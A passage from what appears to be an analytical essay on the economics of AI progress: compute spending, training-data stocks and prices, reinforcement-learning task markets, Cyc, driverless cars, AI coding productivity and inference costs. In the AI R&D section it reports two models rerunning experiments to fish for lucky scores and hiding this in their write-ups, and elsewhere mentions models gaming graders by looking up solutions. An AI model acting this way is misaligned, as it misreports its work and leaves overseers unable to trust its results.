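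Efficiency can also make revenue harder to earn, because rivals that can match last year's model cheaply cut their prices. Both companies face a price war with Chinese developers. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Lower prices leave developers with less money for the next training run unless customers use much more AI.

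Even on the optimistic view, spending can grow rapidly for only a few more years unless AI speeds up economic growth. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn roughly $110 billion a year. If that revenue tripled annually while the world economy grew 5% a year, it would exceed world output in under seven years, and customers would run out of money well before then. So if AI has not clearly sped up economic growth by the early 2030s, developers will have to rely mostly on better chips and algorithms. Gains of 1,000-fold will then take at least four or five years instead of two and a half, unless algorithms improve faster than threefold a year.

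## Training data: a fixed stock or a price

A larger training run needs more data as well as more computing power. For years the data for language models cost little, because developers could copy existing text from the internet. That text is finite, and some researchers have warned that developers will soon use it up. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped produce the best-known forecast, told Fortune (2024) that "there is a serious bottleneck here." His group estimated the size of a fixed stock of data and when it would run out. But developers can also buy data, pay people to write it or have models generate it, so part of the problem is price.

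### Forecasts of when the text will run out

Developers measure text in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. A token is about 0.8 English words. Training takes about six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a given amount of computation, the best results come from about 20 tokens per parameter. A run of C operations therefore calls for this many tokens:

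D = √(20C / 6)

By this formula, a training run with 100 times as much compute needs ten times as much text, and a run the size of Grok 4's needs about 41 trillion tokens.

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, most likely around 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They assumed that trends would continue and that nobody would find much better ways of using data, but called these assumptions unrealistic. They saw only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training runs by 2040.

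The 2024 rewrite of Villalobos, Ho and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?* (2022) starts from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the median to 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, but training on the same text several times can be as useful as training on up to five times as much new text. After both adjustments, Epoch AI estimates that the stock is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens.

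The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they would reach 300 trillion in 3.9 years, which agrees with the paper's median date of 2028. The team gave an 80% chance that the date would fall between 2026 and 2032.

Developers often *overtrain* a model, meaning they train a smaller model on more text so that it costs less to run. This uses up the stock of text sooner.

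| Forecast | Usable text | Year it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, high-quality text | 10 trillion tokens | about 2024 |
| 2024, no overtraining | 300 trillion tokens | 2028 |
| 2024, overtrained 5-fold | 300 trillion tokens | 2027 |
| 2024, overtrained 100-fold | 300 trillion tokens | 2025 |

The main date moved by four years because the estimate of usable text grew 30-fold. In 2022 the team assumed that good training text was about half web pages and half edited sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can work better than edited text and that repeating text a few times does little harm.

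### The forecasts in late 2026

The 2022 forecast was roughly right about demand but underestimated supply. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than the estimated total supply of 10 trillion. This was possible because more of the web turned out to be usable than expected.

The 2028 date is harder to check because leading developers rarely publish the size of their training sets. By 2025, Epoch AI estimated that those sets were growing 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a leading set would now hold about 180 trillion tokens, more than half the stock. The true figure may be much lower, since developers have moved computation into training for reasoning, which uses little human text.

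Private messages and closed social networks could bring the total stock of text to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues expected this to delay the shortage by only a year and a half and to seriously harm users' privacy. Images and video might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, if a model can learn as much from them as from text. If data use grows 2.7-fold a year, a tenfold larger stock lasts 2.3 years longer.

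Progress would not stop as soon as the training text ran out, because developers could keep the training set fixed and enlarge the model. Epoch AI estimates that this could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more computation before they level off. If the computation used in training runs keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase would take about three years.

### What the text would cost to write

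In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025), Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel estimate what the training text for 64 language models would have cost if developers had paid people to write it. They assume that people write 30 words a minute for $3.85 an hour, and find that the writing would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the computing used to train the models.

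Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. At 1,800 words an hour, writing that much text would take 6.7 billion hours and cost $26 billion. That is between 34 and 103 times the cost of the computing for a leading model in 2025, which was hundreds of millions of dollars.

Both assumptions deliberately keep the estimate low. The wage is about half the US federal minimum of $7.25, and 30 words a minute is a typing speed that leaves no time to think or check a fact. Someone who earns $30 an hour and writes 500 words an hour costs 28 times as much per word, which would bring the cost of Llama 3's text to $720 billion. Kandpal and Raffel compared their method's estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with the real cost of producing it, which was about 400 times higher. At that rate, Llama 3's text would cost $10 trillion, almost a tenth of what the world economy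 produces in a year.

These figures describe what the labor was worth, and they support the argument that writers deserve payment. They don't predict what a developer will pay for existing text, because the writers did the work for other reasons and copying it costs almost nothing. What the developer pays depends on courts and contracts. Anthropic settled a case over pirated books used in training for $1.5 billion, according to BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion-Dollar Valuation*. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The settlement, the largest over copyright in US history, equals about two weeks of that spending.

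The sum is more useful for text that doesn't exist yet. At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, a billion dollars buys 580 billion tokens, or 4% of Llama 3's training set. Villalobos and colleagues considered hiring ten million people to type 40 words a minute, eight hours a day. Working every day for a year, these typists would produce 70 trillion words, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Commissioning general text in bulk therefore faces a high economic barrier.

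### What developers buy instead

After training a model on general text, developers train it further on examples and tasks that teach particular skills. This takes far less human data, so they can afford to pay much more for each piece.

Some training data already exists as records of people's work. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, lists prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behavior in an app and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, has been offering failed start-ups up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for their internal chats, emails and code, according to 新浪网's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026).

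Developers also commission new material from experts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers. On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes an answer good. Each set took a few hours, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

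*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports, citing a financial document, that the supplier Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, passed about two thirds of it on to its contractors and kept the rest. At that rate, if a set takes three hours, a writer on $45 an hour earns $135 and the customer pays about $200. If a lawyer on $400 an hour does the work, the customer pays $1,800.

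| What a developer buys | Price |
|---|---|
| Text written by a model | about $15 per million tokens |
| Text written by people at $3.85 an hour | $1,700 per million tokens |
| Record of a user's behavior in an app | $150 to $440 |
| Complete record of a work task | about $1,500 |
| Practice task with automatic scoring | $200 to $2,000 |
| Working copy of a website or office program | $20,000 to $300,000 |

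### Practice tasks that score themselves

The last two rows of the table cover *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. For example, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom apartment for certain dates on a copy of a rental website, and the grader would check its answer. People have to build the website, the task and the grader, but the model produces the attempts. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 model learned to reason by generating trillions of tokens of attempts at human-made problems, which totaled tens of millions of tokens.

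Barber and Denain heard from 18 people at AI developers and data start-ups for an early 2026 account of this market. Most said a task costs $200 to $2,000, and rare, complex programming tasks up to $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to SemiAnalysis. One interviewee quoted about $300,000 for a good copy of a product like the chat program Slack. Exclusive access to the data costs four to five times as much.

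A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts succeed or all fail, because no attempt is better than the others. Buyers want tasks on which the model initially succeeds at least 2 or 3% of the time. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success.

Graders are the weak point, because a model may earn a high score by looking up the solution or finding a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that they need many rounds of testing to prevent this, and that finding experts is easier than checking their work. Money does not guarantee quality either. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, and that a spot check of 138 of the tasks found real faults in 59%. Some buyers now measure whether a batch of data improves their models, and blacklist suppliers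 whose data does not.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay more per task. If a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, one round of training on a task costs $480 in computing. Using the task in five runs costs $2,400, so a developer who saves $1,000 by buying a bad task may waste more than twice that on computing. Mechanize sells such tasks. The $15 rate is closer to what a customer pays than to what a developer pays to run its own model. The argument also weakens as computing gets cheaper, unless tasks get longer at the same rate.

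### Data spending is still small beside computing

Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that leading developers spent far more on computing than on data, and that it would expect the reverse if data became the bottleneck. Comparing the two kinds of spending is therefore a rough test of whether that has happened.

The available figures suggest that human data is still a small expense compared with computing. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a Time investigation that found each leading American developer spent roughly $1 billion on human data in 2025. Anthropic's computing bill is now close to $40 billion a year. The six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Revenue at Mercor, a data supplier, grew 70% in a year, while Anthropic's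 spending on computing quadrupled. One supplier is a poor guide to the whole market, though, especially since developers have been moving data work in-house.

ddkang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, reaches the opposite conclusion, but counts only the extra computing for the later stages of training. Most of a developer's computing goes to general training, experiments and serving customers. Both comparisons can be correct, and they suggest that data is already a large cost for some skills without being a limit on the whole business.

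Developers can also use computing to produce training data. Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, cites efficiency gains of six- to ninefold from selecting, filtering and generating text, and recommends that open projects spend at least 80% of their computing on this. At 80%, only a fifth is left for training, so a single model benefits only if the gain is more than fivefold. With gains of six- to ninefold, that fifth is equivalent to 1.2 to 1.8 times the whole budget spent on training alone, and the next model can reuse the data.

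### When models learn from their own output

At $15 per million tokens, text written by a model costs less than a hundredth as much as text written by the lowest-paid people in Kandpal and Raffel's calculation. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, three times as many as in Llama 3's training set. If such text were as useful for training as human writing, it would end the shortage of training data.

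Models trained on model output may get worse with each generation, a problem researchers call *model collapse*. Suppose one sentence in a thousand describes some unusual fact, and a model writes a thousand sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the successor can't learn it or pass it on. Over repeated rounds, rare facts disappear while common ones survive. Experiments reviewed by Villalobos and colleagues found this pattern, with output becoming more uniform and less realistic each time.

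The damage is much smaller when developers keep human text in the training data, because each generation of models can still learn the unusual fact from it. More varied training data also helps. Collapse is mainly a danger for developers who discard the original data, which nobody has a reason to do. A harder problem is that AI-written pages are spreading across the web, so newly collected text may contain model output that developers can't recognize.

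Generated data can add something new if a reliable check removes the mistakes. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, which worked because the rules determine who won. AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from generated examples. In 2024 there was good evidence that generated data helped in mathematics, programming and games, but the evidence for ordinary writing was unclear. Since then developers have probably come to rely heavily on generated data, and their models have kept improving, which makes general collapse unlikely. But developers rarely disclose what they train on, so this improvement is little evidence of how well generated data works where nobody can check it.

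### Data that money cannot hurry

Some information doesn't exist yet and takes time to produce. A bigger budget can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. It can pay for ten trials at once, but if each trial depends on the one before, they have to run in sequence. Epoch AI notes that under current rules, any drug approved through clinical trials by 2030 is already in development, and expects physical research to advance less than digital research by then. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, depended on a database of structures that laboratories had measured. Fields without such a database can build one only as fast as they can run experiments.

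Developers can buy more real examples of a rare event only if more observation would turn up more of them. If something happens once in a million hours of driving, a developer of driverless cars can collect a hundred examples by paying for a hundred million hours on the road. But a financial crisis that strikes the world once a decade supplies only ten examples a century, however much a developer spends. Simulation can provide more examples when people understand an event's causes well enough to reproduce them, but they usually don't understand financial crises that well.

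Money can buy some of the training data for skills with no checkable answer. No test can prove that a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like, according to 凤凰网. Buying written standards costs less than paying professionals to grade every attempt. If a lawyer charging $400 an hour took ten minutes to grade each of 64 attempts, one round of practice on one task would cost about $4,300. A set of standards costs $1,800 once, and another model can apply it cheaply to any number of attempts.

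But the model then learns to satisfy the written standards, which may leave out much of what the lawyer knows. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this gap to widen, because the cost of automating a task falls with the price of computing while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. They also warn that a model used to check another may share its blind spots. Their argument is theoretical, and it probably understates how much people can reduce the cost of checking by breaking work into parts that a machine can test. It is strongest for judgments that only later events can settle, such as whether a legal strategy or a line of research was wise. Experts can be paid for their opinions on these now, but they may be wrong, and a model trained on their opinions will learn their mistakes.

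## Hand-coded knowledge and driverless cars: when the cost is engineering

Chips and training data have market prices that a forecaster can look up. Engineering is harder to price because nobody knows in advance how many years of skilled work a new system will take. Two long projects depended mainly on engineering. Cyc, an attempt to write down human common sense by hand, cost about $200 million over four decades and never reached its goal. Driverless cars cost about 500 times as much and repeatedly missed their expected dates, but in 2026 passengers take hundreds of thousands of paid rides in them every week. AI tools now do part of the engineering, so its price may be changing.

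### Writing down what everyone knows

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, wrote programs in the 1970s that made small mathematical discoveries by following rules of thumb. The programs always stopped making new discoveries eventually, and he concluded that a machine needs common sense to keep learning. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named two lasting obstacles to building large software. The work takes too much labor, and the resulting programs are brittle, meaning that they fail on problems their builders did not foresee.

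Lenat's team planned to fix the brittleness permanently with a single, very large effort. From 1984, they entered statements such as "You have to be awake to eat" in a logical language that a computer can reason with. They also entered the rule that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table.

Lenat knew that a program able to learn from text would take less work to build, but he thought it couldn't work yet. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the example of police who arrested demonstrators "because they feared violence." A reader knows that "they" means the police, but would take it to mean the demonstrators if the sentence ended with "because they advocated violence." Lenat argued that word statistics can't settle such questions, and that a program has to know something about police and demonstrators already. A program meant to acquire common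 sense by reading would therefore need common sense before it could read. He planned to solve this by writing about a million rules by hand, after which Cyc would start learning the rest from text in the mid-1990s.

### The budget was right and the goal was missed

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice as much. By 1995 the team had written a million rules in about 100 person-years, so each rule had taken about a fortieth of the time he expected.

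Some of the work went into rebuilding the system. At first every rule had a number for its certainty, but dozens of people were inventing these numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and nobody could keep them consistent. The team replaced the numbers with statements that one rule is more likely than another. It also had to sort the rules into contexts, because some hold only in certain settings. For example, people can't see each other's noses in total darkness, and vampires exist only in stories.

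Lenat wrote in 1995 that Cyc was approaching the point where it could learn from text. It never learned on the scale he had planned, and the team kept writing rules. An obituary, *Douglas B. Lenat*, gives final totals of more than 2,000 person-years and 25 million rules. The labor matched his higher estimate from 1986 almost exactly, but the number of rules was 100 times his minimum.

Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) reported that the company was working with banks to detect insider trading. The system had flagged one possible case after inferring that two people knew each other because an organizational chart showed they had once sat next to each other. Cyc's known commercial uses kept a small company in business, but they were close to what ordinary database and expert-system software could do and did not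 bring general intelligence any nearer.

Lenat had treated common sense as an economic barrier that a known method could overcome with one or two thousand person-years of work. He found the money and put in the work, but then discovered a knowledge barrier, because nobody knew how many rules would be enough or whether any number would be. Counting the rules didn't help in judging progress. Lenat himself called the count a "red herring," since one general rule about professions can replace a million specific ones, such as the rule that surgeons are rarely masons.

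### Learning from text after all

Language models use the approach that Lenat had rejected. A model that learns to predict the next word in trillions of words of text has to pick up many facts that nobody bothers to state. Few books explain that people have to be awake to eat, but characters in stories wake up before they have breakfast. By about 2019, language models could correctly answer around nine in ten questions like the one about the police and the demonstrators.

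The newer approach did not use less human labor. By Kandpal and Raffel's low estimate, writing Llama 3's training text would have cost 130 times Cyc's whole budget, but developers could copy text that already existed. They also replaced most of the remaining labor with computing, which, unlike a logician's time, gets cheaper every year. The computing for a single leading model in 2025 still cost at least as much as Cyc did in 40 years, so the newer approach won by working better rather than by being cheap. Leading models have become more expensive to train, although the cost of reaching any given level of ability has fallen.

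Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, defends the aim of the project in *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*. He wrote after Lenat's death in 2023 that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done." Models have become far more capable since then, and it is unclear how much of his complaint still applies. Either way, the leading developers are not trying to fill the gaps by writing millions of rules.

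### Why driverless cars kept missing their dates

In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people could ride in self-driving cars within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have taxis without steering wheels in service in 2021. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year. By 2023 the industry had spent roughly $100 billion, and driverless taxis were running in only a few cities.

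In 2016 Ari Allyn-Feuer predicted that "Level 4" cars, which drive themselves within a limited area without a human ready to take over, would not be on the market or close to it by 2021. He cited the "long tail of unusual situations." Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list this among his successful forecasts. The carmakers did miss their dates, but calling the forecast a success is slightly generous, because Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a small service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020.

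A simple example shows why unusual situations are so expensive. Suppose a car can't handle the following:

| Kinds of situation | How often each one comes up | Failures per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every 1,000 miles | 1 |
| 10 | Every 10,000 miles | 1 |
| 100 | Every 100,000 miles | 1 |

Removing the first third of the failures takes one repair, the next third takes ten, and the last third takes a hundred. Engineers also have to drive 100 times as far to encounter one of the rarest situations as to encounter the most common one. Each third therefore takes about ten times as much work as the one before, and a team that extrapolates from its early progress will promise a date that is much too early.

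Proving that a car is safe is also slow. If deaths occur at a rate of p per mile, the chance that a fleet drives n miles without one is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is 3. Americans have roughly one road death per 80 million miles, so a company needs about 240 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars have a lower death rate. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 11 years to cover that distance.

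Many companies gave up before getting that far. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. The companies that continued were pursuing a large market. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so the industry's $100 billion equals about three cents per mile driven in a single year. Cyc needed far less money but had no comparable market.

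### Paid rides in late 2026

Waymo now runs a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas, or 14 cities by the count in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The company does not disclose the exact size of its fleets, but Bloomberg estimates cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) add up to more than 3,600 cars, over 1,200 of them in San Francisco. New cities are opening faster than the early ones did. In Dallas, Waymo took its first public riders in February and opened the service to everyone in August, according to *From the road* (Waymo, 2026). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company made that expansion within a week in October, across five areas.

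The best figures come from California, where companies must report to a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. But the third quarter as a whole had 3% fewer rides than the second, probably because Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months until the end of July.

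Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, down from about ten per million in the second. This count includes any contact, however minor, so it can't be compared directly with police or insurance figures for human drivers. In Waymo's own published studies, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

Driverless cars still need help in unusual situations, but remote staff can now provide it at low cost, so a company can launch without first building a car that never needs help. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about once every 200 miles. If each case takes two minutes and the cars average 25 miles an hour, remote helpers work about 15 seconds for every hour of driving.

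Waymo doesn't publish what a vehicle or a mile costs, so outsiders can't tell whether fares cover the cost of running the service. It designed its new Ojai van to use fewer sensors than its older cars, which should make each vehicle cheaper. Washenko (2026), in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, reported the van's full release in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August. Empty driving has raised costs, however. In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. If every mile costs the same, this increase alone raised the cost of carrying a passenger one mile by 13%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas.

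### Did driving stay hard?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used driverless cars in 2023 as evidence that such tasks stay hard for a long time. They were right about the delay and its cause. But three years later, the task looks more like an expensive problem than a permanent obstacle, and a few companies seem to have largely solved it, at least in cities they have prepared for.

Replacing human drivers is still a long way off. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter. Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year, so at that rate Waymo's share is about 0.04%. Its mileage nearly doubled over the past year. If it keeps doubling every year, Waymo will reach a tenth of the state's driving in about eight years. If it grows by 50% a year, as September's rides did, that will take about 14 years, until 2040. Forecasts of when driverless taxis will exist and when most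 driving jobs will disappear can therefore be 20 years apart, even if the forecasters agree about the technology. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders care about the later date, and even automating every driving job would not meet their definition of transformative AGI.

Driving is also an unusually demanding example. A program that drafts letters is useful even if one letter in a hundred is bad, because a person can discard it, but a car that crashes on one trip in a hundred is useless. The steep rise in engineering effort needed for greater reliability matters most for tasks where mistakes are dangerous and nobody can catch them in time, and only a minority of office jobs are like this.

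### Twice as many changes from the same programmers

If AI makes engineers more productive, projects like these should become cheaper. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that put no limit on spending for AI tools. In June 2025, its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output of *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program) within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

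The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The changes also got larger, so developers were not simply cutting the same work into smaller pieces. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain.

It is less certain how much of this was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Two stricter methods gave smaller gains, one of which could be due to chance. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but productive people may also choose to use AI more. The gain was 44% in newer code but only 12% in code from before 2022, which is too small to be statistically reliable. The researchers regard the company as an unusually favorable case,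 so typical firms probably gain less.

Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer, and the tool cost of each pull request rose more than tenfold. The tool still costs much less than a developer's salary. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, the total cost of a pull request falls from about $710 to $360 if AI caused the whole doubling in pull requests, and to about $510 under the more cautious estimate.

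Much of the extra work fell to code reviewers, and the load on each one doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with automated reviews rose to 84%. The company did not have to undo changes more often than before, which suggests that obvious faults did not become more common, but some problems in code take years to appear.

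### More code, slightly more software

AI has increased the amount of finished software, which is what customers pay for, much less than the amount of code written. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, with similar developers a year earlier who had not yet adopted AI coding tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of these tools, from simple autocomplete to agents that work alone.

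| Output per developer | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases | 1.3-fold |

The closer the measure is to a finished product, the smaller the gain. Demirer and colleagues explain this by the people who still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and values below 1 mean that each is of little use without the other. If both count equally at the start, output Y depends on AI's contribution X and human effort H as follows:

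Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With H fixed at 1, raising X from 1 to 2.8 increases output by 24%, and raising X without limit increases it by only 26%. Once code is plentiful, improving code-writing tools further adds almost no output until the human steps speed up. This limit is not permanent, because AI can take over those steps too, as automated review began to do at He and colleagues' company.

Both studies find that pull requests at least doubled, so they agree more than their headlines suggest. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. Developers have been publishing more new apps since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps has not risen. Either the extra apps are poor or users have not found them yet. The study can't measure quality well, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which accounts for much engineering spending.

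### Can AI do the research?

The engineering that matters most for forecasts of AI is the development of AI itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of chip time each, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour. Neither model had seen the human invention, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

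Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% before correcting for how much it slowed down training, and its improvement seems to have come from methods it had already learned. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups hid or played this down. Fable 5's notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Human researchers therefore had to check everything, which used up some of the labor the models were supposed to save.

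Newer models, which had probably read about the human method during training, did better but still did not match it. They therefore had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two case studies, where agents did all the engineering but the original researchers rejected their conclusions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

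These tests cover only a few tasks, and their results go out of date quickly. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been very fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from METR, a group that tests advanced models. They add that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The results are good evidence that AI could not replace AI researchers in autumn 2026, but weak evidence about whether it could in 2028.

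### Three timetables for the same project

An engineering barrier can fall because someone finds a new method, someone keeps funding the work, or the engineering gets cheaper. A system that needs 2,000 person-years of work, as Cyc did, would take a company with 100 engineers on the project 20 years.

| What happens | Wait |
|---|---|
| The company keeps paying, with no help from AI | 20 years |
| AI raises finished output by 30% | 15 years |
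| AI doubles finished output | 10 years |
| A new route has a 5% chance of appearing each year | 13 to 14 years (median) |

The 20-year figure is reliable only if the estimate of 2,000 person-years is. Lenat estimated the labor accurately, but that labor produced the wrong thing. The carmakers had a feasible goal but badly underestimated the work. When a company is spending money to overcome an engineering barrier, a forecaster should watch how much each further improvement costs and whether the sponsor can afford the next one.

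A new approach comes with much less warning and can make the remaining work on the old one worthless, as happened to Cyc and, earlier, to BASF's naphthalene process for indigo.

Automation is the easiest of the three to track, because researchers can measure output per engineer every few months. They should count finished, tested work, since a 17-fold increase in lines of code has so far brought only 30% more releases. The 30% figure could rise quickly if models learn to check their own work honestly, which both models failed to do in Epoch AI's test.

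## The cost of running AI, task by task

In December 2024 OpenAI let outsiders test an early version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of that year, had scored 5%. o3 scored 87.5%, at an estimated cost of $4,560 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. AI did not become cheaper than people at this work until much later.

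### From $4,560 a puzzle to $12

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of about $27 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% and wrote 57 million tokens per puzzle, or about 45 million words. Using 172 times as much computing roughly halved the share of puzzles it got wrong.

The dollar figures are less certain than the scores. OpenAI wasn't selling the model, so ARC Prize had to estimate what its tokens would have cost. It first estimated about $3,000 a puzzle for the expensive setting. In spring 2025 it raised this to possibly $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The current figure of $4,560 is based on the price of a related model, $80 per million tokens. All three estimates are for the same amount of computing.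 The o3 that OpenAI began selling in April 2025 was a different model, according to ARC Prize, so no customer ever paid these prices.

A year after the o3 test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the same benchmark for about $12 a puzzle. o3 had cost almost 400 times as much, but $12 was still more than twice the human price of $5. If the cost then fell fivefold a year, AI matched the human price about six months later, in mid-2026, roughly 18 months after it first solved most of the puzzles.

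A similar score could already be had more cheaply in December 2024. Contestants in a public competition had written programs for these puzzles that needed little computing, and a combination of many of those programs scored 81% on another hidden set. The programs were built for the puzzles, whereas o3 could also write software and answer science questions. A low price for one test score is therefore weak evidence that general ability is cheap.

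### A proof that nobody needs twice

A high price matters less when a task needs doing only once. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof reportedly took up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. The problem's $1 million prize would not have covered that cost, but nobody has to pay it again, because anyone can copy the proof.

If the proof cost $20 million, it would have used three and a half hours of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026, when the company had committed to spend about $50 billion, or $5.7 million an hour. That is a modest price for solving a famous problem. The same money would pay 100 mathematicians $200,000 each for a year, but nobody knows how many years of their work the problem would have taken. Without a known human cost to beat, the only limit on the price was what OpenAI was willing to spend.

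Cheaper computing matters more for the many problems that are less famous. According to Klainerman, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts from many fields of mathematics on October 6. Three hundred results at $20 million each would have cost $6 billion, so the average cost was presumably far lower. If the cost of a proof of a given difficulty fell 13-fold a year, one that cost $20 million in September 2026 would cost about $120,000 two years later, which a university department could afford.

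The proofs also need checking. A computer can do that cheaply if they are written in a formal language, but a mathematician still has to spend time deciding whether a result matters. Klainerman adds that a machine can establish a fact by working through a huge number of cases and leave people with little idea why it is true.

### Following the cheapest model

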